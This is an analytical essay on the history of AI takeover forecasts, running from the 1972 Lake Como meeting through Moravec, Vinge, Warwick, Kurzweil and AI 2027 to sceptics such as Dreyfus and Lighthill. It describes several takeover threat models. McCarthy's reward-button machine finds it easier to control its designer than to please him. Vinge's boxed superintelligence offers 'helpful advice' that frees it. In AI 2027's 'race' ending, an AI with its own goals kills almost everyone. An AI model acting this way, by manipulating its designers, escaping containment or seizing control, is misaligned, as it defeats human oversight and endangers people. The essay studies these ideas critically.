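Ten men met from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como, to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Michie had spent almost two years arranging the meeting. The others were McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, the British computer scientist Peter Landin, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Balfour was the only one without a background in the field, and Michie wanted him as a "lay assessor". William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's wife Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist, also came, but Olson listed her with the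 other wives as a "non-conferee".

Michie gave everyone two copies of his questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked when human-level machines would arrive, on a scale from five to 50 years, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Their reading included Good's paper on the first ultraintelligent machine and a critical article by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who later became one of the field's best-known opponents.

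Powell found the group's list of risks in an unpublished outline by Green. It includes:

- loss of freedom, as people hand over decisions to machines
- loss of control, because people can no longer understand complex systems
- networks that run cities by themselves and disregard human values
- help for "political megalomaniacs"
- "democratic tyranny", through better ways to detect, persuade and coerce people
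- "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence"

Only the first three could lead directly to a takeover by machines, since megalomaniacs and tyrannical majorities are people. Competition could make a takeover more likely by encouraging people to build systems before they know how to control them. The group also discussed whether people might merge with intelligent computers to form "mixed societies", but couldn't agree on whether this would be good or bad.

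Michie described the loss of control in more detail in *Nature*. He expected ordinary computing to link the systems that run a city's electricity, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals. Work on robots for space and the deep sea would probably give these systems the ability to plan and make decisions. City dwellers might then come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This is a good description of how dependence might turn into takeover without a robot uprising or even a machine of human-level intelligence.

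The group suggested remedies. Michie mentioned audits of computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. Green's outline has the state controlling access to large databases. But nobody proposed limiting research, and the statement they all signed at the end recommended no action. It acknowledged that computing and automation already had important social consequences, and said machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

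Powell argues that this was disingenuous, since the participants said it was too early to speculate and then spent several days speculating. She thinks they had two motives for putting off action: worry about their funding and faith that AI itself would help to solve the problems. The worry about funding applied mainly to Michie. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was writing a report for the British government that would soon turn money away from work like Michie's. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting about "the possible threats to man", under a title that referred to the researcher's social responsibility. By the following summer the title had "implications" in place of "responsibility", and the agenda included benefits as well as threats.

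That timing is suggestive, but Powell claims only that Lighthill's report might have influenced Michie. The charge of disingenuousness is harder to make against McCarthy. Powell takes his remark that it was "too early to speculate" from the historian Margaret Boden, who also wrote that he had refused to attend. Powell corrects Boden about his attendance, because the foundation's records list him as an expert speaker. Before the meeting, McCarthy actually told Michie that *policy* could wait. Someone can honestly speculate about a danger while thinking that nobody can do much about it yet.

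Only Michie tried to keep the discussion going, with little success. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study by the same group, although Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for it. He then tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai, but each attempt failed for lack of money and participants. The group had identified loss of control as a risk, but apart from Michie, its members don't seem to have thought it urgent enough to meet again.

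### McCarthy's case for waiting

McCarthy, whose 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote one of the clearest statements on takeover by any researcher of the time in a letter to Michie dated 21 April 1972. He thought that people could probably write programs more intelligent than humans in every way. He didn't know when, because the field still needed fundamental discoveries and had probably not yet identified the fundamental problems. Progress might require a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's, so it could take five years or five hundred. He didn't expect a period in which robots and people would be equals, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers.

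He nevertheless thought takeover unlikely. Robots wouldn't develop human goals such as freedom or power unless someone made a deliberate effort to program them in, and it was easier and more useful to build machines that told people how to achieve their own goals. He also thought people could devise adequate safeguards. With AI's help, they would understand the consequences of a policy much better than they already did, so they were unlikely to hand over a decision and be badly surprised by the result.

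The first of these reasons is close to Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener. McCarthy gave the best objection to it a few paragraphs later. He imagined a machine whose task is to get its designer to press a reward button, and pointed out that controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. This is a simple example of instrumental convergence, and it means that leaving out human motives isn't enough to prevent a takeover.

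McCarthy's answer depended on how people built AI. The reward-button machine was an example of a system that improves itself without its designers understanding the improvements. He thought this approach might be dangerous without precautions, although existing work on it was too primitive to do any harm. He expected success to come from the approach he favoured, in which people would first understand intelligence and then program it. As Powell notes, the field later largely abandoned hand-written symbolic programs like McCarthy's for neural networks. These learn from examples, and their designers often can't explain what the networks have learned. That is much closer to the approach McCarthy warned about, so his letter is less reassuring about present systems than about the ones he had in mind.

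He took the same position a year later in a memo on government support for AI research, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He wrote that people would be able to stop AI from getting out of hand "if people want to do so", and that they would want to, because nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine, even in a war. He considered AI less dangerous in this respect than nuclear or biological technology, and thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" might use it successfully. He saw little that anyone could or should do about control for now, because the methods would have to come from a better understanding of intelligence.

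People may mistakenly build a machine they can't control, or take a risk with one because a rival is close behind, even though nobody gains from one they know they can't control. The group at Villa Serbelloni had put cut-throat competition on its list, and in *Life* fear of the Russians is one reason America can't switch its computers off. McCarthy also suggested in 1972 that people should ask the first intelligent system what policy to adopt towards such systems, but this works only if they can already trust the answer.

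His case for delay was stronger. It's hard to design safeguards for a machine when nobody knows how it will work, and safeguards for the symbolic programs of 1972 might have been of little use for neural networks. But he didn't say how people would know when to start. He said the machines might be only five years away, and if safeguards also took years to develop, people who waited might not finish them in time.

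### Was the whole field sure that human-level machines were close?

Some prominent early AI researchers came close to fitting the popular story that they were all certain of human-level machines within a few years. Simon had predicted such machines by 1980, and the roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If Moravec was right, McCarthy had changed his mind by 1972. The 1973 memo calls progress "disappointingly slow" and says that nobody could define a programme with a substantial chance of producing high intelligence by a specific time, which was surprisingly frank for a discussion of whether the government should pay for the research.

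Others had been sceptical all along. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered whether machines would get smarter than people and take over. Judging by the machines of the day, he thought the problem was "a long way in the future", if people would ever have to face it. When Minsky made optimistic bets about what the IBM 704 would one day do, John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

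By the early 1970s the scepticism had reached people who were building the systems. Michie thought that primitive but complete "working models" of an intelligent system were not very far off. But he pointed out that a computer could guide a spacecraft to the Moon and back because its world was simple and predictable, whereas a trip to the tobacconist was much harder because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked, and no programmer could provide for everything. The least understood ability was generalising from experience, which he thought central to intelligence. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked AI experts when various products would appear. They began from the view that machines were "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought, although Powell quotes them as also describing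 "a strong mood of optimism".

The poll is the best test of the popular story, and its results contradict that story. Only 27 percent of respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years. The median answer was 50 years, longer than the 30 to 40 years that Grace says was typical of later surveys up to 2015. She also compares the poll's 63 respondents with a collection of published forecasts that contains only eleven others from before 1980. Public statements tend to be more optimistic than private opinions, and a researcher who expects nothing dramatic has little reason to publish a date. Most of the early papers that Muehlhauser looked at didn't mention a date.

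The poll doesn't measure what the field thought in 1960, when Simon made his forecast. By 1972 researchers had seen a decade and a half of slow progress, and some of the 67 respondents worked only "close to" AI and may have been more cautious than its leaders. Almost three in five expected human-level machines by 2022, which was wrong on a strict definition of "human-level".

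## What became of the forecasts that named a date?

Of twelve well-known forecasts that named a date and appeared between 1988 and 2025, three have expired without coming true and nine are still open, two of them until about 2100. Only five of the twelve are about machines taking control. The others are about how capable machines will become, or about other outcomes, such as people merging with machines or going to war over them.

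### Moravec's robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, kept to almost the same date for twenty years, whereas Good's date slipped by many years. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. He predicted human-level machines by 2040 in *Robot* (1999) and again in *Rise of the Robots*, a 2008 article for Scientific American.

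Moravec based his date on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. A thin layer of the retina detects edges and motion in about a million small patches of the image, each about ten times a second. He knew from his own work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so it would need a billion instructions per second (1,000,000 × 10 × 100) to do the retina's work. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as that layer. If the rest of the brain computes as much per gram, matching it takes about 75 trillion instructions per second, which he rounded up to 100 trillion. A home computer in 2008 could do about 10 billion. Computers therefore had to become 10,000 times as fast, a little over 13 doublings, and he expected that to take 20 or 30 years.

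The weak point in Moravec's forecasts is the step from computing power to ability. He admitted that this was an assumption, and said that if it was wrong, people would some day find skills that robots still lacked even with enough computing power. One of his forecasts suggests that it was at least partly wrong. He wrote that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Such a robot needed about 20 billion instructions per second. By Moravec's figures, a few high-end desktop computers could do 50 billion by 2008, but nobody had built the robot by 2010. His forecast for 2040 could still come true, but the growth of computing power isn't by itself a good reason to expect it.

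In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected intelligent machines to displace humanity and welcomed them as its offspring, but he didn't predict a revolt. By 2008 he was "sure" that robots would outperform people at everything, and he expected entire companies to have no human employees or investors. People would still help write the laws governing those companies, and would live much like comfortable retirees. That would be mass unemployment rather than a takeover, as long as the robots kept obeying the laws, but he didn't explain why they would.

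### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, an American computer scientist and science fiction writer, worded his forecast more carefully than most. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He called this change the Singularity, because existing ways of thinking about the future would stop working at that point. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Because a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely without being proved wrong, Vinge also gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

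In 1993, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, so it is already late. But he allowed until 2030, and the forecast stays open until then. He also described what people would see if he was wrong, which few forecasters do. He said hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers couldn't automate the design of more complicated machines, and computers would be very powerful without anything "waking up". Hardware kept improving, so the first of these signs didn't appear.

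Vinge's Singularity might end the human era without machines ruling anyone, if people themselves became superhuman. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence enhance people, either through interfaces so intimate that a person and a computer amount to one superhuman mind, or through biological improvements to the brain. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI from scratch. He was gloomier about what would happen if others became superhuman first. He considered human extinction one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest.

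Vinge argued that people couldn't keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own houses by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. But ten years for a prisoner would be about five minutes for the jailers, who could refuse to act on any advice until they had thought it over. That would be safe but slow, and a less patient rival would get more use out of its own prisoner. Vinge made the same point about building rules into the machine, arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable and that people would compete to build unrestricted machines.

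Vinge's case depends mostly on competition. He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is afraid of it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) classes this as "strong transformationalism", the belief that technology is bound to transform humanity. It contrasts this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more modest view that superintelligence will arrive only if it is feasible and present trends continue, and that neither is guaranteed. The label is a little unfair to the 1993 essay. Vinge conceded that the Singularity might not happen, for instance if single neurons turned out to do far more computing than most researchers believed. He thought it inevitable only that people would build superhuman machines if they could.

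### Kevin Warwick's dates

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was probably the best-known forecaster of a machine takeover in 1990s Britain. How badly his forecasts have fared depends on which report one reads. In *Machines 'could take over planet'*, Connor (1995) covered a talk at the British Association for the Advancement of Science for The Independent. He wrote that intelligent machines could begin to take over by about 2100, and that within 50 years someone would build a computer that matched some human thinking abilities. Tech Monitor, relying on the Daily Telegraph, reported that Warwick had told the association's annual conference that robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years, and could decide to destroy the human race soon after. Marshall, who met him for the magazine Computing, reported that he predicted humans could be at the mercy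 of computers by 2050.

Tech Monitor's report is undated, but if Warwick gave the talk in the 1990s, the 15 years ended by 2014 at the latest. It may be the talk that Connor heard. If so, two newspapers covered the same talk and reported dates for the end of human rule that were most of a century apart. Connor's account is more reliable, because he quoted Warwick at length, while Tech Monitor was summarising another paper's summary.

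The quotations in Connor's report are heavily hedged. Warwick said that a new form of life was "possible", that it would be "crazy to say it can't happen", and that the worst outcome could be that machines take over. Even the 50-year forecast would take very little to fulfil, because computers already matched some human thinking abilities in 1995, as Warwick pointed out when he mentioned chess.

Warwick sounded much surer when he wrote for himself, but he left out the date. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) told readers of Times Higher Education that humanity's reign would end "before long". Once machines had intelligence comparable to that of humans, people must be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and maybe human pets. The article accompanied his book *March of the Machines*, whose blurb did give dates, promising robots with the brain power of cats within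 five years and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to 50. No robot had the brain power of a cat by 2002, but publishers often write their own blurbs, so it would be harsh to blame Warwick for that forecast.

Warwick argued that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger or faster. Machines would become far more intelligent than people, partly because they can spread their thinking across networks, so he concluded that they would dominate people. Given how people treat less intelligent animals, he thought nobody should count on the machines being kind. He also doubted that people could just switch them off, because a country that turned off its automated defences would be at its enemy's mercy, and the internet was already too big and too useful to turn off. *Life* had attributed a similar point about defences to Minsky in 1970.

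One of Warwick's examples weakens his argument. He wrote that if someone were born with 1,000 times normal brain power, ordinary people could probably give them "the concrete wellington treatment" and drop them in the Thames. That seems right, and it means that less intelligent beings can defeat a far more intelligent one if they have the numbers and physical strength. Intelligence brings dominance only in combination with other things, such as weapons. Warwick did go on to imagine an intelligent network in charge of missiles and pilotless fighters, so his forecast depends on people deciding to give machines control of such weapons.

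Andrew (1999), in a review of the book's revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, found that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes his conclusion close to a tautology. If "the stronger army" just means whichever army wins, nobody learns anything from hearing that the stronger army will win. The definition also makes it much harder to show that machines are becoming more intelligent. Winning at chess is a sign of intelligence in the ordinary sense, but a chess computer can't dominate anyone away from the board. Warwick's argument depends on the ordinary meaning when he describes the progress of machines and on his own definition when he concludes that they will rule.

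Andrew also thought that Warwick was comparing the wrong opponents. In a takeover, a breakaway group of machines would face people and all the machines still under human control, rather than unaided human brains. This makes takeover look rather less likely. It is a good reply if those other machines stay under control, but when engineers build thousands of machines to the same design, whatever makes one break away may affect the rest.

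Warwick's department had built a group of small wheeled robots known as the Seven Dwarfs, which could avoid obstacles, look for a recharging station and improve with practice. Warwick acknowledged an enormous gulf between them and a machine that might challenge humanity, but Andrew felt that he still underestimated how far machines were from the flexibility of living things. Warwick also tended to attribute motives to machines. In the book he suggested that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing in the first game that it was the better player.

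Andrew concluded that Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting an imminent and deliberate takeover, though he thought the warning deserved careful attention. He was more worried that people would come to depend too much on machines that seemed reliable and then run into an unforeseen bug. His main example was the millennium bug, the predicted failure of computers that stored years as two digits, which did far less damage than many people had feared.

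Warwick later worked on a way for people to avoid defeat. He had said in 1995 that people would be left behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains". In 1998 a doctor implanted a radio transmitter in his arm, and in 2002 surgeons connected his nervous system to a computer through an array of electrodes. In *I, Cyborg*, published that year, he argued that people should upgrade themselves to keep up with machines. When *March of the Machines* came out in paperback in 2004, its subtitle had changed from *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World* to *The Breakthrough in Artificial Intelligence*.

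### Kurzweil's merger and de Garis's war

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s. As Fisher and Severini explain, he described it as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence. People often list him among those who forecast a takeover, but a merger would not be a takeover if people joined with machines willingly and went on making the decisions.

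Kurzweil based his date on what he called the law of accelerating returns. Any single technology improves along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then very fast, and then levelling off. He argued that a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off, and that each curve is steeper than the one before, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially. This improves on extending the trend in computer chips for ever, because it allows for chips reaching a limit. But it also makes the law hard to refute, since a defender can respond to any example of a stalled technology by saying that another will soon replace it. Kurzweil traced the pattern back to the Big Bang and called the Singularity humanity's "destiny", and many critics have accused him of arguing like a theologian.

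Some of Ray Kurzweil's nearer dates have passed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019, which was too high by decades. He also expected that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and that people would still be arguing about how machine intelligence compares with human intelligence. With three years left, that forecast looks much better than the one about life expectancy.

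In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on artificial brains, predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. He thought it almost inevitable that the two sides would fight a war before the end of the century, killing billions of people. This war would be between people and could break out before anyone had built an artilect. Machines could also take over without it, so whether the war happens would not settle whether they take over.

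### Pearson's ten years

A 2015 Trusted Reviews interview with the British futurist Ian Pearson, *Robots could dominate humanity by 2025, says futurist*, is the clearest case of a takeover forecast whose date has passed, at least judging by its headline. Pearson said "I think it could happen in the next 10 years", and explained that someone could have a conscious computer smarter than a human by then. If people developed such a machine too early, he said, they would be trusting to luck that it didn't want to take over the world. He wanted them to wait until at least 2040 or 2045, when he thought they could raise their own IQs to 100,000.

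Robots had not come to dominate by the end of 2025. But Pearson said only that they could, which someone might say of an event with a one in ten chance. He gave no probability, so his forecast can't be given a Brier score. Trusted Reviews credited him with "over 85% accuracy" at forecasting ten years ahead, but didn't say who had checked. The interview was part of the promotion for a Terminator film.

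### *AI 2027*

The most detailed dated forecast is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. It tells in short steps how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 blog post about the next five years had held up well. When Alexander launched the new scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he admitted only a few mistakes in that post. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He had also expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't appear.

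The dated part of the scenario runs to the end of 2027. AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027, then take over the rest of AI research and reach superintelligence within months. The scenario then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and in 2030 the machines kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops to build safer systems, and a small group of people stays in charge. The end of 2027 therefore won't settle the takeover forecast, which is part of only one ending and runs to 2030.

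Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, gives each of the next three years 15 percent, and spreads the rest over later decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80 percent chance that the event comes in some other year. Eli Lifland, another co-author, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman programmer, so he thought the scenario's date was probably too early even as he helped to write it.

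In early 2026 the authors marked their own predictions for 2025. They estimated a pace for each measure, so that a pace of 50 percent means that progress was half as fast as in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at roughly 65 percent:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was supposed to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted rise.
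- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.
- A leading company was supposed to be worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace.
- AI was speeding up AI research by less than they had expected, mainly because they now thought they had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

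Most of the qualitative predictions also held up, though some were easy. The forecasters graded their own work, which risks leniency, but they chose a fairly harsh method. They rejected a plain average over the individual predictions, which would have given 75 percent, because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power.

They calculated that at 65 percent of the pace, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. During 2025 they had already moved their own forecasts later, but they then began to move them earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he meant an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all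 its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the grade in August to between 70 and 90 percent, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75. The new grade is not directly comparable with the earlier 65, because they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, where they had done badly. They thought their section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had been very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because they had expected China to merge its AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power. The AI Futures Project also admitted that it had been wrong about security. The fictional company in its scenario could already keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet safe from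 the AI agents of the time.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to their original year in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. A company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without such an AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Lifland's summary of another forecast, which gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

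The biggest reason for the change was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had risen by about 29 points a year, up from 15, or about 1.9 times as fast. They also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario.

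This relies heavily on one estimate. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, the same calculation attributes only an 8 percent speed-up to AI. The 80 percent figure is presented as a guess, and the published report omits the evidence that growth in computing power can't explain the acceleration. Being five months ahead on this measure is also consistent with having been behind on the average of all measures in August.

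Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the whole approach, comparing the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on what AI does in their everyday work. Naam finds that real work is much messier than test questions, and that the length of task OpenAI's systems could finish with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. His objection is strongest against the task lengths in *AI 2027*. METR's figures for Anthropic instead measure how fast test scores are rising, but most of those tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, so the same doubt applies to them.

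Three of the scenario's predictions fall due at the end of December 2026: the leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue, it would be valued at $2.5 trillion, and AI would complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80 percent success. The coding prediction may be difficult to settle because, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The predictions of superintelligence in 2027 and a takeover in 2030 are still open. If companies pause for part of 2027 and the superhuman researcher doesn't appear, the forecasters and their critics will disagree about whether the pause was long enough to excuse the missed prediction under the condition about a slowdown.

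Some new warnings of takeover also have dates. Lifland says he is very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to 12 months, or by November 2027. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano warns that a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027. These warnings have the same form as Warwick's and Pearson's forecasts. They may be good reasons to act, but because they are worded with "might" and "could", they will not have been wrong if nothing happens.

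### The scorecard

Here are the twelve forecasts, roughly in order of date.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Stated certainty | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | Believed it | 2038 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, then the end of the human era | "Surprised" if before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 | Open |
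| Warwick, reported by Connor | 1995 | Machines begin to take over | "Could" | About 2100 | Open |
| Warwick, reported by Tech Monitor | Probably 1990s | Robots match humans, then may decide to destroy them | "Could" | 15 years later | Expired |
| Warwick, reported by Marshall | Undated | Humans are at the mercy of computers | "Could" | 2050 | Open |
| Moravec | 1999, again in 2008 | A robot with human intellectual abilities | Believed it | 2040 | Open |
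| Kurzweil | 2005 | People and AI merge | "Destiny" | Mid-2040s | Open |
| de Garis | 2005 | A war over building godlike machines | Almost inevitable | About 2100 | Open |
| Moravec | 2008 | Lizard-like robots do household chores | "Will", later "perhaps" | 2010 | Expired |
| Pearson | 2015 | A conscious machine smarter than people, and robot domination | "Could" | 2025 | Expired |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Superintelligence | Most likely year, with later medians | 2027 | Open; revised later, then back to 2027 |
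| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | 2025 | Machines take over and kill almost everyone | One of two endings | 2030 | Open |

The forecasts about machines taking control are Warwick's three, Pearson's and the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. The dates of two of these five have passed, and both were forecasts only that it "could" happen. The forecasters revised very little. Only *AI 2027* has published a series of changes to its dates, unless one counts Moravec's move from 2038 to 2040.

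Nine of the twelve forecasts are still open, mostly because they looked so far ahead. The three that expired all had deadlines of 15 years or less, while the open ones, apart from the two in *AI 2027*, had deadlines decades away. That a forecast is still open is not evidence that it is right. The twelve are also not a fair sample of all forecasts about the rise of machines, because they are the ones that became famous.

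Hardly any of these forecasts can be given a Brier score, even after they fall due, because only *AI 2027* gave probabilities for its dates. The next deadline is the end of 2027. Vinge's window and the "race" ending both fall due in 2030, and the next date in the table after that is 2038.

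## How have confident denials fared?

People who said machines would never master a particular skill have mostly been wrong, except about robots doing manual work. People who said only that it wouldn't happen soon have done much better, although machines learned to use language and write programs sooner than several of these people expected. Nobody can yet judge the claim that capable machines will never take control, because it usually has no date and such machines don't exist.

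These denials are easy to confuse with one another. Someone can believe that human-level machines are a century away and would be extremely dangerous, or that they will arrive in five years and do as people ask.

### What Dreyfus thought programs could never do

The best-known early sceptic was Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) checked Herbert Simon's forecasts for 1967. Simon had predicted that a computer would be chess champion, compose music and produce an important new mathematical theorem, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus found little sign of any of this. The chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Another program's supposedly new geometrical proof, which one reviewer thought worthy of the highest praise,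 dated from about 300 AD.

Dreyfus saw the same pattern in every part of the field. Researchers had an early success, made large promises and then ran into unexpected difficulties. He was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. *AI prediction case study 2*, a later assessment on the forum LessWrong, finds his prediction all the more impressive because he had no background in AI.

Dreyfus also made a larger claim, that digital computers could make no significant progress with everyday language or with games as complex as chess. Progress would require an entirely different sort of machine, of which the human brain was the only example. One of his arguments was about context. A reader works out what a word means from the words around it, but their meanings depend partly on that word. People manage because they can leave several meanings vague and settle them together. Dreyfus thought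 that a digital computer had to make each item definite before it could go on, so it would need the meaning of every word before it could fix the meaning of any.

Today's language models get round this on ordinary digital hardware. They represent each word as a long list of numbers and repeatedly adjust all the lists in light of one another, so no word has to be settled before the rest. Although the numbers are always exact, the meaning they represent can stay vague until late in the process. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, spotted the weakness in Dreyfus's argument long before anyone built such a system. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which appears on The Daily Papert, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm might work as evidence that no algorithm could.

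Dreyfus was more accurate about how machines would have to learn. He pointed out that people learn language, and learn to recognise varied shapes, from examples rather than rules. Modern neural networks also learn both from examples. His defenders can fairly say that hand-written rules never got very far with either. But he had ruled out digital computers altogether, and these networks run on them.

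Chess embarrassed both forecasters and skeptics. Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. That year, a program called Mac Hack beat Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of such predictions. But no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and his survey makes up the first part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He found some respectable work on automation and on computer models of the nervous system, but widespread discouragement about the robots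 meant to connect the two.

The main cause Lighthill gave was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid multiplication of possibilities as a problem grows. If a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn, the next four turns can go in 810,000 ways and the next eight in more than 650 billion. A computer that is a thousand times as fast can search only about two turns further ahead. He concluded that programs worked only when people had built a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem into them.

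That was a fair account of the programs of 1972, and he was right to doubt the scientists who wrote to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. His mistake was to judge which tasks machines would manage later by the limits of existing methods. A network also needs a great deal of knowledge, but it learns this from millions of examples instead of having people type it in.

| Task | Judgement at the time | What happened later |
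|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Dreyfus: within reach of digital computers only to a small extent | Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a Go champion in 2016 |
| Translation | Dreyfus: no program could do it properly; Lighthill: poor commercial prospects | Millions of people use it every day |
| Reading handwriting | Lighthill: "completely out of reach" | Banks had machines reading cheques by the 1990s |
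| Understanding ordinary speech | Lighthill: the large sums spent on it "wholly wasted" | Phones take dictation |
| Human-level coordination of hand and eye | Lighthill: "negligible hope" | Not achieved by 2026 |

Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, goes further than the table, holding that neural networks outperform people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had found stagnation, all except problem solving. This probably overrates machine translation of literature. AI has since improved at problem solving. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But Olympiad problems are precisely worded. The problems Dreyfus thought hopeless require someone to work out first which facts matter, and AI is still much less dependable at those, as Naam found when he looked at everyday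 work.

According to the *Lighthill report* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Lighthill also expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the robot-building that held AI together. That period ended in the late 1990s, when AI was still a field and at least one laboratory at MIT was building humanoid robots.

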